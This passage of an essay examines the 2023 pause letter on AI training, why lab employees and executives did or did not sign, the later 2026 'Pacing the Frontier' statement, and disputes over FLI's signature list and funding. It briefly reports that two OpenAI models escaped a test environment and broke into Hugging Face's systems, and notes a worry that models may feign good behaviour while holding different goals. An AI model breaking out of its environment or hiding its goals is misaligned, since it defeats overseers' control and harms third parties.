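A false alarm was also quite likely. Zvi thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be an existential threat, though he didn't rule it out. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post complained that FLI had linked GPT-4 to many dangers without explaining what a slightly more powerful model would do, or why the pause had to happen now. Another answered that GPT-4 was already helping OpenAI develop GPT-5, and that if GPT-5 could then build GPT-6 on its own, it might be impossible to stop the process. A third, who had used GPT-4 for programming, said that it mostly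 saved people the tedious part of the work, and that the chance of GPT-5 building its own successor was about zero.

Some of the letter's supporters answered the worry about timing. Chris Leong, another commenter on that post, thought it was too late to choose a better moment because FLI had already published the letter. He wrote that people rarely do the same thing twice, so supporters had to either back this letter or not. Someone else asked how anyone would know when AI was close enough to the precipice for others to see it too, and expected that slowing down would be harder later, with more companies moving faster. MaxRa, who was fairly new to AI governance, disagreed. They expected the public and politicians to be much more willing to act in a few years, once AI had affected the economy and culture, and they were wary of risking a lot of reputation on a letter that might not be well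 thought through.

In a related argument, Barnett suggested that people might tolerate only so much delay to AI in total, and that it would be better to save it for when AI was close to being dangerous. When someone summarised this as a claim that the budget for delay was fixed, he clarified that he only thought a fixed budget was possible. He accepted that delaying now might make it easier to delay again, which was one of the main arguments for signing.

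Waiting for the right moment to pause works only if people can recognise it. Barnett thought it would be fairly obvious when AI was becoming dangerous. Zvi doubted that anyone would be confident they were one step away from dangerous AI. If Zvi is right, any alarm early enough to be useful will look premature to many people.

Zvi later conceded part of Aschenbrenner's point. In his 2025 post on FLI's superintelligence statement, he wrote that people had used the pause letter for years to attack later proposals. The letter didn't prevent all later appeals, though. When Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, it cited, according to Zvi, its own research on self-improving AI, the kind of specific evidence that critics had found missing from FLI's letter.

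### Alignment research without new models

Belrose led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies open language models. She wrote her essay for a debate about pausing on the Effective Altruism Forum, when the six months proposed in the letter were nearly over, so she was arguing about pauses in general rather than explaining why she hadn't signed.

Her main argument was that alignment research depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first try, so engineers have to watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. Users could still trick GPT-4 into writing harmful things, but she didn't count this as a failure of alignment. She considered an assistant aligned if it honestly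 tried to do what its operator wanted, even if a clever user could fool it.

She thought history supported her view. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and the occasional toy experiment. She called this period the last "pause" and believed it had achieved very little and left the field with some misleading ideas. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, replied that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which she had given as an example, got some things right and described something like the direction the field later took.

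The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks because researchers then had no capable language models, whereas during FLI's pause they would have had GPT-4, released two weeks before the letter. They would hardly have run out of things to learn from it in six months. Belrose's complaint would be much more convincing if the pause lasted five or ten years.

Other commenters questioned whether GPT-4's good behaviour meant what she thought it did. A model might learn to please the people who train it while having different goals, in which case researchers could learn very little from its politeness. The disagreement matters because researchers had good reason to want a stronger model to work on if GPT-4 really was well aligned, but still had plenty of work to do without one if it only seemed to be.

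Belrose also predicted several effects of a pause imposed by one or more Western countries. The least careful researchers would move to labs in other countries or work for them remotely. Legal labs would exploit loopholes, for instance by building models with fewer parameters and using them more efficiently, much like Byrnes's substitution. Safety researchers might need government approval for their experiments, which would slow them down too. A voluntary six-month pause by a few companies would end before most of this could happen.

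### Short pauses and long ones

One critic objected that Belrose was attacking a temporary, partial pause, which its supporters wanted only as a stopgap on the way to international rules. Belrose answered that a global pause might not follow, and asked whether a partial pause would then be worse than none. This is a fair question about FLI's letter too, since several signers valued the six months mainly for what might come afterwards.

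How much each objection matters depends on what sort of pause one has in mind.

| Objection | Six months, large training runs only | Many years, large training runs only | Many years, worldwide, including hardware and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Weak | Strong | Mostly gone, if anyone can police research |
| Wrong target | Applies to anyone who shares Taylor's view | The same | Mostly gone |
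| Overhang | Weak | Strong | Mostly gone |
| Lost lead | Serious only for a short lead | Strong, since rivals can catch up to the limit | Serious only if rivals cheat |
| Crying wolf | Strong | Strong if it starts too early | Strong if it starts too early |
| Lost feedback | Weak | Strong | Strong |

The middle column is the worst on nearly every count, which helps explain Holden Karnofsky's doubts about a partial pause. The worldwide pause he wanted in *We're Not Ready* would also have stopped companies from building more hardware for AI, which would have dealt with most of the overhang.

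But someone would have to enforce a pause that broad everywhere, for years, while computers get cheaper. Belrose opposed even a successful worldwide pause because she thought the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett had a similar worry about indefinite pauses. Someone who shares both their fear of tyranny and Byrnes's fear of substitution will struggle to find any pause they could support.

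Few people still defended a plain six-month pause by September 2023. Many participants in the Effective Altruism Forum debate had signed FLI's letter, but none of them argued for the pause it described. One alternative was for the leading lab to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study, and then pause for slightly less time than its lead over other labs. In the example above, a lab twelve months ahead could stop for nearly a year on its own without losing first place, while a lab three months ahead would have less than three months. But the lab would need to know both how far ahead it was and how close it was to danger.

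Barnett could accept a general call to slow down if labs moved their effort from algorithmic progress to safety. But he objected to a government ban on scaling because he thought it was better to slow algorithmic progress.

### Useless and harmful at once

Some critics said both that a six-month pause would achieve nothing and that it would do damage. Zvi found this frustrating. He thought Ege Erdil had made "quite a short trip" from asking what good six months would do to claiming that even a permanent pause wouldn't reduce the risks. He suspected many people had learned to feel helpless about AI, or would reject any change that wasn't a complete solution.

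Some of the objections combine the complaint that six months is too short for useful safety research with the complaint that a pause would create an overhang. These weaken each other, because the overhang and the time for research both grow with the length of the pause. If six months is too short for researchers to learn much, it is probably also too short for labs to build up a dangerous amount of spare hardware. A critic can still think that both effects are small and that the harm is slightly larger, but this is a much milder objection than most people seemed to be making. Supporters who dismissed the overhang because six months is so short, then promised great things from six months of safety research, have the same problem. Zvi mostly avoided it by expecting very little from the pause itself and a good deal from the precedent.

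Aschenbrenner could consistently call a pause both useless and harmful, because the harm he feared came from the public alarm and did not depend on how long the labs stopped. Byrnes was also consistent, since he never called the pause useless. He thought it would change what researchers did, but in the wrong direction.

The remaining argument, that a pause would be useful practice, doesn't depend on the pause having large direct effects. One Effective Altruism Forum user who agreed with Barnett was surprised by how many people there supported the pause, given how much had been written about the dangers of fuelling races. They doubted that many people expected GPT-5 to be an existential threat, and they weren't yet convinced that practice was a good enough reason to pursue a bad policy. But if a six-month pause would do as little direct harm as the numbers above suggest, the practice wouldn't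 need to be very valuable to outweigh that harm.

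## People employed at AI labs

FLI's letter asked the frontier labs to stop some of their work, so safety researchers there who signed it were publicly opposing their own employer's plans. At least three signed, all at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign, and nobody who worked at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have signed.

### Lab staff who signed

The three who signed are Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, all of DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists their jobs but not their reasons for signing. Krakovna had co-founded FLI, so she would probably have supported the letter wherever she worked. Kenton's and Kumar's signatures are better evidence of whether ordinary DeepMind researchers felt able to sign, though both may well have heard about the letter from Krakovna.

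János Kramár was probably a fourth. The early copy of the Future of Life Institute's list gives his name without a job or employer, and a researcher with that unusual name worked on safety at DeepMind. Anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic who signed without naming an employer would be just as easy to miss. The early copy also covers only the first days of a list that now has 31,810 names, so someone from either company could have signed later.

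Four people on the early copy worked elsewhere at Google, about eight at Microsoft and two at Meta. Most were software engineers, and one managed customer accounts. None mentioned safety work. Curtis Huebner, the head of alignment research at EleutherAI, a much smaller developer of language models, is also on the early copy. His colleague Nora Belrose later argued against pausing.

One of the Google engineers, O'Callahan (2023), published his reasons in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, and stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Google. He agreed with the letter and thought its measures were very likely to do good. He worried about extinction, though he doubted it was certain, and about people losing their jobs faster than they could learn new skills. He also expected criminals and armies to use AI in ways that would take time to defend against. He thought any one of these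 was a good enough reason to slow down.

O'Callahan thought the two best objections to a pause were China and the overhang. He thought China was unlikely to overtake the West, because Western-aligned countries led in training large models, controlled the supply of the most powerful chips and had most of the best researchers. He also expected the Chinese government to be careful, since it disliked social disruption. He doubted that the overhang, if it happened at all, would outweigh the benefits of a pause. He would have been delighted by a pause but didn't expect one.

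He also denied that he had signed to help one company against another. Readers might have suspected this because a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have restricted OpenAI first and given Google time to catch up. So a DeepMind researcher who signed was probably asking their employer to give up less, at least in the short run, than an OpenAI researcher would have been. This might explain why the known signers were at DeepMind, but there are only three or four of them, and one helped found FLI, so her friendships may explain the pattern just as well.

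### What the labs' leaders said

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of DeepMind, did not sign the letter. FLI cited both men as evidence that the top labs knew AI was risky. The letter's footnotes include an interview in which Altman said he was "a little bit scared" and another in which Hassabis urged caution.

Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The complaint was reasonable, but Altman could have helped define where to pause by publishing how much computation GPT-4's training run used.

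Altman and OpenAI also objected to a factual mistake in an early draft of the letter, in which FLI asked labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told WIRED that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and that it had spent more than six months working on GPT-4's safety and alignment after training it. WIRED later replaced the draft wording in its story, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), with the final version.

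The mistake made FLI look careless, but correcting it didn't weaken the case for a pause. It's easier for a company to promise not to train a bigger model for six months if it isn't already training one. OpenAI might have been able to make that promise without changing its plans much. But Wong spoke only about what the company was doing at the time, so we can't tell how soon it intended to start its next big training run.

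Hassabis later explained that he hadn't signed because he thought a six-month moratorium wouldn't help. Only the people who signed would have stopped, he said, when the whole world needed to, including China, and nobody would have monitored them. He also thought a pause could make things worse. If chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, a gifted programmer in a garage might have as much computing power as a data centre by the end of it. He thought the race in 2023 was already bad, but saw some hope while it had only a few leaders who all knew each other.

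His ten-year example is a better argument against a ten-year pause than against FLI's. His point about who would stop is also weaker coming from him than from most people. If he, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all signed and kept their word, the three leading labs would have paused. His complaint about monitoring is stronger, because they still couldn't have checked on each other.

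Hassabis and Jaan Tallinn drew opposite conclusions from the small number of leading companies. Tallinn thought it was a reason to agree on a pause quickly, before there were a dozen companies to persuade. Hassabis feared that a pause would itself lead new companies to enter the field. Their disagreement is partly about how long a pause would last, since very few newcomers could have built a frontier lab in six months.

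Two days after the press began covering the letter, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, was not ready to commit to a pause. Google owned DeepMind, so Hassabis would probably have needed Pichai's agreement to stop a large training run.

Anthropic's spokesperson was friendlier but also didn't say whether the company supported the pause. He told Kahn that debate about safety was helpful and pointed him to an earlier company blog post on AI safety. Amodei didn't sign the letter.

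FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that executives hadn't halted their work because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This may be true, but it was the organiser's explanation, and neither Altman nor Hassabis had given it as a reason for refusing to sign. Their reasons could also be true, since someone can sincerely believe that a pause wouldn't work and also be glad not to lose six months.

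Kenton could sign to say that DeepMind ought to pause, and readers would understand that the decision wasn't his. If Altman had signed, people would have expected OpenAI to pause immediately. The executives' refusals are therefore fairly good evidence that their companies didn't intend to pause, but little evidence of what their staff wanted.

### Hinton and the safety staff not on the list

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, was at Google when FLI published the letter and left that spring. Meyer wrote that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while he worked for Google. This could suggest that he would have signed if he had been free to.

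But after he left Google, Hinton said he hadn't signed because people in China wouldn't stop if people in America did. FLI was still collecting signatures then, so he could have added his name if his job had been the only obstacle. His employment seems to have affected what he said about companies, but disagreement with the letter was at least as much a reason he didn't sign.

Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo all worked at OpenAI on safety or policy. Paul Christiano had worked there before he founded the Alignment Research Center. None of the four is listed in FLI's PDF or on the early copy, but that doesn't tell us whether they opposed the letter or discussed it elsewhere. FLI cited a 2022 paper by Ngo on the alignment problem in the letter's first footnote. This shows that FLI thought his work supported its description of the danger, but it isn't evidence that he supported a pause.

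Aaronson published his doubts about the letter during his year at OpenAI, so at least one person there could discuss it in public. But he was a visiting professor criticising a letter aimed mainly at OpenAI, so his case doesn't show how the company would have treated a permanent employee who supported it.

### Possible reasons for silence

Lab employees may have kept quiet because of company rules, fear for their jobs, loyalty, a wish to keep their influence, or disagreement with the letter. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and most of it concerns one or two people.

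The best evidence of company rules comes from an engineer at a large technology company who signed the letter and spoke to WIRED. He didn't know whether six months would be enough but thought people needed the time to work out policies. He asked the magazine not to name him because he wasn't authorised to talk to the media, but that restriction evidently hadn't stopped him from signing. O'Callahan signed and then wrote about it under his own name, so Google had no rule strict enough to stop him. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had stricter rules, but nothing public shows that either company told staff not to sign.

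Later events showed that criticising OpenAI could cost former employees money. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published a letter about AI risks and the treatment of people who raise them. According to Newsday, they asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements that could cost former staff their equity. OpenAI had recently released all its former employees from such agreements, after an outcry on social media over its exit paperwork.

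These agreements applied to people who had left, and an employee in March 2023 may not have known about them. Signing the pause letter might not have counted as disparagement. The agreements show that OpenAI was willing to use money to discourage criticism, but not that they kept anyone from signing FLI's letter.

The explanation that employees feared for their jobs has similar support. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* reports that all four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter withheld their names, as did two of the seven former employees. People usually withhold their names because they expect trouble, though that could be awkwardness with colleagues rather than dismissal. A current Google DeepMind employee signed the 2024 letter by name. The known signers in 2023 were also at DeepMind, but one person isn't enough to show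 that disagreeing was more comfortable there.

Hinton is the best example of something like loyalty. Meyer reported that Hinton avoided criticising any company while he worked at Google. He was a famous scientist in his seventies and probably had little reason to fear for his career, so consideration for his employer seems a likelier explanation. Google's rules could also have played a part.

Some lab employees may plausibly have not signed because they wanted to keep their influence inside the lab, but this is hard to test. A safety researcher might reasonably think that one more signature matters less than having managers listen when a dangerous model appears. Altman, Hassabis and Hinton didn't give this as a reason, though anyone who had it would have good cause not to say so. Kenton and Kumar either weren't worried about losing influence or thought the letter was worth the risk.

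Of the possible reasons for not signing, disagreement has the most direct evidence, because Altman, Hassabis and Hinton all said what they disagreed with. People outside the labs, who had no jobs there to protect, gave similar reasons. Steven Byrnes and Matthew Barnett, for example, weren't working at frontier labs when they argued that a pause might backfire. So an OpenAI researcher who opposed the letter wasn't necessarily protecting OpenAI, and one who said nothing might have held any of the views held outside the labs.

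### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months after the pause letter, all three lab heads, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had by then left Google, also signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signers.

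Other senior staff at the labs also signed the statement, including OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati; Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei; and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque signed both the statement and the pause letter. Mostaque ran Stability AI, so running an AI company didn't rule out signing the letter, although Stability AI was best known for generating images and had less to lose from a limit set at GPT-4.

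The Center for AI Safety wanted to create common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. FLI's organisers had wanted much the same, but their letter also made a demand. According to Meyer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said that longer statements can bury their main message and that people might object to small details. This fits the response to FLI's letter, which Ben Pace and Zvi Mowshowitz both refused to sign because of particular sentences.

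Meyer thought Altman and Amodei liked the statement because it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit them later. He also pointed out that Altman had called FLI's letter short on nuance and then signed a 22-word statement. Altman could fairly have answered that a warning needs less technical detail than an instruction to stop.

Hassabis thought carefully about signing the statement and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the claim that there was no risk, which he associated with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. He later said the statement had worked, because anyone who dismissed the need for a safety debate would now have to explain why so many serious people wanted one.

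The statement makes it hard to argue that the lab heads refused FLI's letter because they didn't believe in the danger or were afraid to mention it in public. AI hadn't changed much in two months, so differences between the two texts, and perhaps between the organisations behind them, probably explain most of the difference in who signed. FLI had asked for a pause, which would have hurt the labs commercially and which many people thought wouldn't work. The Center for AI Safety's statement didn't ask for one, so we would expect Altman to sign it whether he had refused FLI for commercial reasons or because he thought the pause was a bad idea.

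### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control. They said companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

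The number of signers rose from 1,134 in early reports to 1,224 a day later. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted Andrew Trask's count from the evening of publication, which used LinkedIn to estimate each company's size.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and related Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

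These are shares of all employees, including people in sales and accounting, and Zvi thought senior staff had signed at a much higher rate. The signers included Dario Amodei; Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who led safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Zvi thought it was wise that the AI workers' statement asked for preparation instead of immediate action, used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and left the full existential threat unstated. People could therefore sign without believing it was time to slow down or holding any particular view of the risks. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

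Some did want to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race towards machines that improve themselves, and wrote that companies had to coordinate to survive it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as viemccoy, opposed stopping but liked the idea of asking the government for something the labs couldn't do themselves. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind mainly wanted to ensure the option to slow down existed.

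Carroll is also listed on the early copy of the pause letter, as a doctoral student at Berkeley. If that entry is genuine, signing didn't stop OpenAI from hiring him later, and at least one OpenAI employee who wanted the option of a slowdown in 2026 had publicly asked for one in 2023.

OpenAI's endorsement resembles its earlier sentence about limiting the growth of computing power "at some point", which FLI had quoted in the pause letter. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI might speed up so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to slow it down. The company again accepted that a slowdown might be necessary without agreeing that it was necessary yet, but this time it offered to help build the means of slowing AI down.

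Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter despite its weaknesses, thought the new statement also understated the danger. According to Zvi, Soares welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time but objected to the suggestion that better security and oversight could control a superintelligent machine.

### Comparing the three requests

The three texts asked very different things of a lab employee's own company.

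| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the signer's employer | Stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Nothing specific | Nothing immediate |
| Request to governments | Impose a moratorium if the labs don't pause quickly | No particular policy | Help develop the tools for a later slowdown |
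| Position of the labs | None endorsed it | The heads of three labs signed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Known support from lab staff | Three safety researchers at DeepMind, plus names on the early copy | Many senior staff | More than 1,200 employees |

Lab employees signed most readily when their employers didn't have to give up anything immediately. The table isn't enough to show that they put their companies first in 2023, because the documents also differed in other ways.

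*Pacing the Frontier* also answered some of the objections to the earlier letter. Hassabis had asked who would monitor a pause and how it would include China. Someone who refused to sign in 2023 for those reasons could support an international effort to build monitoring tools in 2026 without having changed their mind, and someone who had refused in order to protect their employer could sign just as easily.

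The evidence about AI had changed as well. A few weeks before the 2026 statement, Anthropic argued in published research that its models already wrote most of the code it merged into its own software. Then OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reported widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. An employee who had thought a pause at GPT-4 was premature might reasonably have felt differently after that.

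Employer support probably helped too. Someone at Anthropic who signed in July 2026 was agreeing with their chief executive, while someone at OpenAI who signed in March 2023 would have been asking theirs to change course. Even if both had the same opinion of AI, the one in 2023 would have had more reason to hesitate. We can't separate this effect from that of the smaller request, because the companies might not have endorsed a statement that asked them to stop.

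Trask's figures show that we can infer little from a missing name. Around nine in ten Anthropic employees hadn't signed on the first evening, even though their chief executive had and the statement wouldn't hurt the company in the short run. Presumably they hadn't all refused out of fear or disagreement. Some were busy, some may not have heard about it in time, and some probably don't sign public statements.

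The same figures make the lack of known signers at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 less striking. Suppose the two companies had 40 safety researchers between them (a made-up number), each deciding independently. If each had a one in ten chance of signing, roughly Anthropic's rate in 2026, the chance that nobody would sign is about 1.5%. At one in thirty, roughly OpenAI's rate, it is about 26%. Safety researchers were probably more willing to sign than the average employee, which would make an empty list more surprising. But it would be less surprising because FLI's request was much more demanding and colleagues tend to influence each other.

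## Doubts about the sponsor and the signature list

Some complaints were about FLI and the signature list rather than the proposed pause. In the first few days, almost anyone could add a famous person's name to the list. Elon Musk, whose signature was genuine, had given FLI money and was setting up a competitor to OpenAI. Four researchers objected to how FLI had cited their work, and Daniel Eth, who works on AI risk, thought FLI had handled the whole effort badly.

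### False names

Sam Altman and Bill Gates were both at the top of the signature list while the letter was still under embargo. Altman's name was odder, since he seemed to be asking his own company to stop. When Gorrell asked about them, FLI's Anthony Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and by the next day the rapper Ja Rule seemed to have signed too.

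Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reported false entries for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and for Yann LeCun of Meta. FLI soon deleted LeCun's name, but he had already noticed it, and one LessWrong commenter thought most of the damage to FLI's reputation had been done by then. Several people working in AI told Gorrell privately that they were shocked to see some of the names and "didn't trust any of it". Reporters had to check the well-known names one at a time. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque had signed, and Max Tegmark vouched for the signatures of Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

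The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) blames an early leak of the letter for the names that people maliciously added "before we were prepared to publish widely". A LessWrong user did post about the letter before its release, and a moderator hid the post a few hours later for fear of breaking the embargo.

It is less clear that the leak forced FLI to launch early. Zvi thought FLI had released the letter slightly sooner than it intended, and that this might be connected with the fake signatures, but FLI didn't say in its FAQ that it had moved the date. The leak also explains only part of what went wrong, since it can't account for Ja Rule's name or for the return of Altman's after FLI had removed it. Even with the form leaked, FLI could have prevented most of the harm by checking names before publishing them.

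For Ben Pace's earlier petition to *The New York Times*, he or his fellow organiser, Jacob, read every name before adding it, and they left off any they weren't sure about until they had talked or thought it over. They looked at new names every hour or two, so genuine signatures went up in batches during the day. As far as Pace and others could tell, FLI let names appear automatically and deleted the fakes as it noticed them. Pace thought that checking emails from the high-profile signers would have delayed their names by 6 to 48 hours, and he offered to help.

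His method would have been too slow for the whole letter. At one minute per name, checking 30,000 signatures would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and FLI couldn't have kept up by hand in the first week. But the first 1,100 names would have taken under 20 hours, and most of the embarrassing forgeries were of people so famous that a volunteer would have spotted them in seconds. FLI could have held back the famous names and let the rest through.

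After pausing the list, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added an email check to the form. It now verifies every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its data vetting team review each signature. Anyone listed by mistake can write to FLI to have the error corrected.

FLI also described its checks a bit loosely at the time. It told Vice that the signatories had been "independently verified through direct communication". Vice, which put the total at more than 30,000, took this to cover all of them, but FLI can't have spoken to that many people in a few days. In the FAQ, FLI vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

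The Center for AI Safety verified signatures more carefully two months later. Before launching its one-sentence statement on extinction, it built a system that made signers confirm their work email addresses. It also published only names above a certain level of prominence, so there were far fewer to check. The process was slower, and someone helping with the statement had to explain to impatient readers why new signatures were taking so long to appear.

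### Why the totals differ

The table below sorts the published totals into names displayed, names submitted and names FLI had approved. The right-hand column is a best guess, because hardly any sources explain what they counted.

| Date | Total | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Over 1,100 | Kahn | Names on display |
| 31 March 2023 | Over 1,800 | Reuters | Names on display |
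| 31 March 2023 | Over 3,300 | FLI's FAQ (1,800 chief executives plus 1,500 professors) | Part of the submissions |
| 31 March 2023 | Over 30,000 | FLI's newsletter | All submissions |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | FLI's PDF | Approved names |
| Spring 2023 | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec | All submissions |
| February 2026 | 33,705 | Saved copy of FLI's page | Approved names |
| Later in 2026 | 31,810 | FLI's page | Approved names |

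The four figures for the end of March can't all be counts of the same thing. Reuters' total is smaller than the number of chief executives and professors in the FAQ, even though both have the same date. Most likely Reuters counted the names on a page that FLI had stopped updating. (FLI kept revising the FAQ, so it may also have put in its figures a little later.)

Struckman and Kupiec give no source for their figure of 50,000. If it came from FLI and covers every submission, then FLI had approved a little over half of them by early May. The rest would have been forgeries, duplicates, signatures with unconfirmed email addresses, or names that had not yet been checked. This would also explain how FLI could have over 30,000 signatures in March and fewer in May.

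The latest change is harder to explain. The letter's page on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website later showed about 1,900 fewer signatures than a copy saved in February 2026. FLI may have removed duplicates, or some signers may have asked to be removed.

None of this makes much difference to how many safety researchers signed. The whole field had perhaps a few hundred people, including students and policy staff, so they would be a tiny part of any of these totals.

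### Musk's money

Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Vice, and FLI used his money to fund an early programme of academic grants in AI safety. In a story on 31 March, Reuters described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor. It later corrected this to "a major donor", and a syndicated copy carried the correction by 5 April. By then others had repeated the error. A *Forbes* article that a commenter quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum cited Reuters for the claim that Musk's foundation was FLI's main source of money, and suggested that Musk was using FLI to launder his own concern about OpenAI.

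FLI's biggest donor was Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI tokens of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. InfluenceWatch values the gift at $665.8 million, while 36Crypto's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute After SHIB Donation* reports that FLI got about $500 million for it. The figures probably differ because FLI could not sell the tokens for their full value on paper. By either figure, Musk's 2015 gift was at most 2% of Buterin's.

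Critics in March 2023 had some excuse for getting this wrong. FLI now calls Buterin's gift "widely-reported", but a year after the letter, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) still presented the size of FLI's funds as news.

FLI's other donors gave much less. By 2022 it had received about $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. InfluenceWatch also lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge as donors. Founders Pledge is linked to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

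The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addresses the worry about its donors in *Finances*, saying that it takes no money from big technology companies or from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, and naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says he has no role in its decisions. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that Buterin said publicly in 2026 that giving the money didn't involve him in FLI's policies. By then he no longer felt closely aligned with FLI.

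FLI's accounts support the claim that it doesn't depend on current donors. It spent about $17 million in 2024, of which individual and new donors gave $85,000 and nearly all the rest came from its endowment. An organisation funded this way can displease almost anyone, including Musk, without endangering its budget. However, the accounts are FLI's own and date from after the letter.

In an earlier version of its finances page, the Future of Life Institute wrote that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", who had been on its board since it was founded. FLI has since reworded this, and now presents him as an ordinary member of a five-person board, bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules as the others. Tallinn was an investor in Anthropic, and the letter would have held back OpenAI first, so he was a better candidate than Musk for a donor with both a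 stake in a rival lab and real influence at FLI. Nobody who discussed the letter at the time seems to have made this argument, and it isn't a very good one, because Tallinn wanted Anthropic to stop as well and talked openly about how worried he was by its plans.

### Musk's new company

Musk's motives looked worse. He had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. According to press reports from the week before the letter, he decided in 2018 that OpenAI was falling behind Google and offered to take it over. When Altman and the rest of the board refused, Musk left and went back on a promised large donation. He said at the time he was leaving because Tesla's AI work created a conflict of interest.

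Musk's plan to start an AI company to compete with OpenAI became public in mid-April 2023. Nevada records showed that he had incorporated X.AI on 9 March, nearly two weeks before the date on the letter. He had secured thousands of Nvidia processors and was trying to recruit engineers from DeepMind and other labs. A new company would have lost very little from a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and could have used the time to catch up with OpenAI.

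This is a good reason to discount Musk's signature, but a much weaker reason to distrust the letter. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting it, and called the idea that it was a plot against a competitor "quite hilarious". If Tallinn's dates are right, people at FLI first discussed writing a letter twelve days after X.AI was founded, and there is no sign that any of them knew about the company. Tallinn, Bengio and Stuart Russell had their own reasons for wanting a pause, which they had explained at length.

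Musk may not have expected much from the letter either. By June he was saying that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to a pause, according to Fortune (2023). That is some evidence against the idea that he wanted to hold OpenAI back for six months, though he would be unlikely to admit it if he did.

The commenter who quoted the *Forbes* article had signed the letter and thought it did more good than harm. They saw perhaps a 20% chance, with a lot of uncertainty, that Musk's rivalry with OpenAI was the real force behind it. That seems too high given what Tallinn and Tegmark have said about how the letter started, but it shows that someone could take the suspicion quite seriously and sign anyway.

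FLI had also faced controversy in January 2023 over a proposed grant to a Swedish media foundation. None of the safety researchers who explained why they weren't signing seems to have mentioned it, and Vice and Reuters left it out of their critical stories.

### The researchers FLI cited

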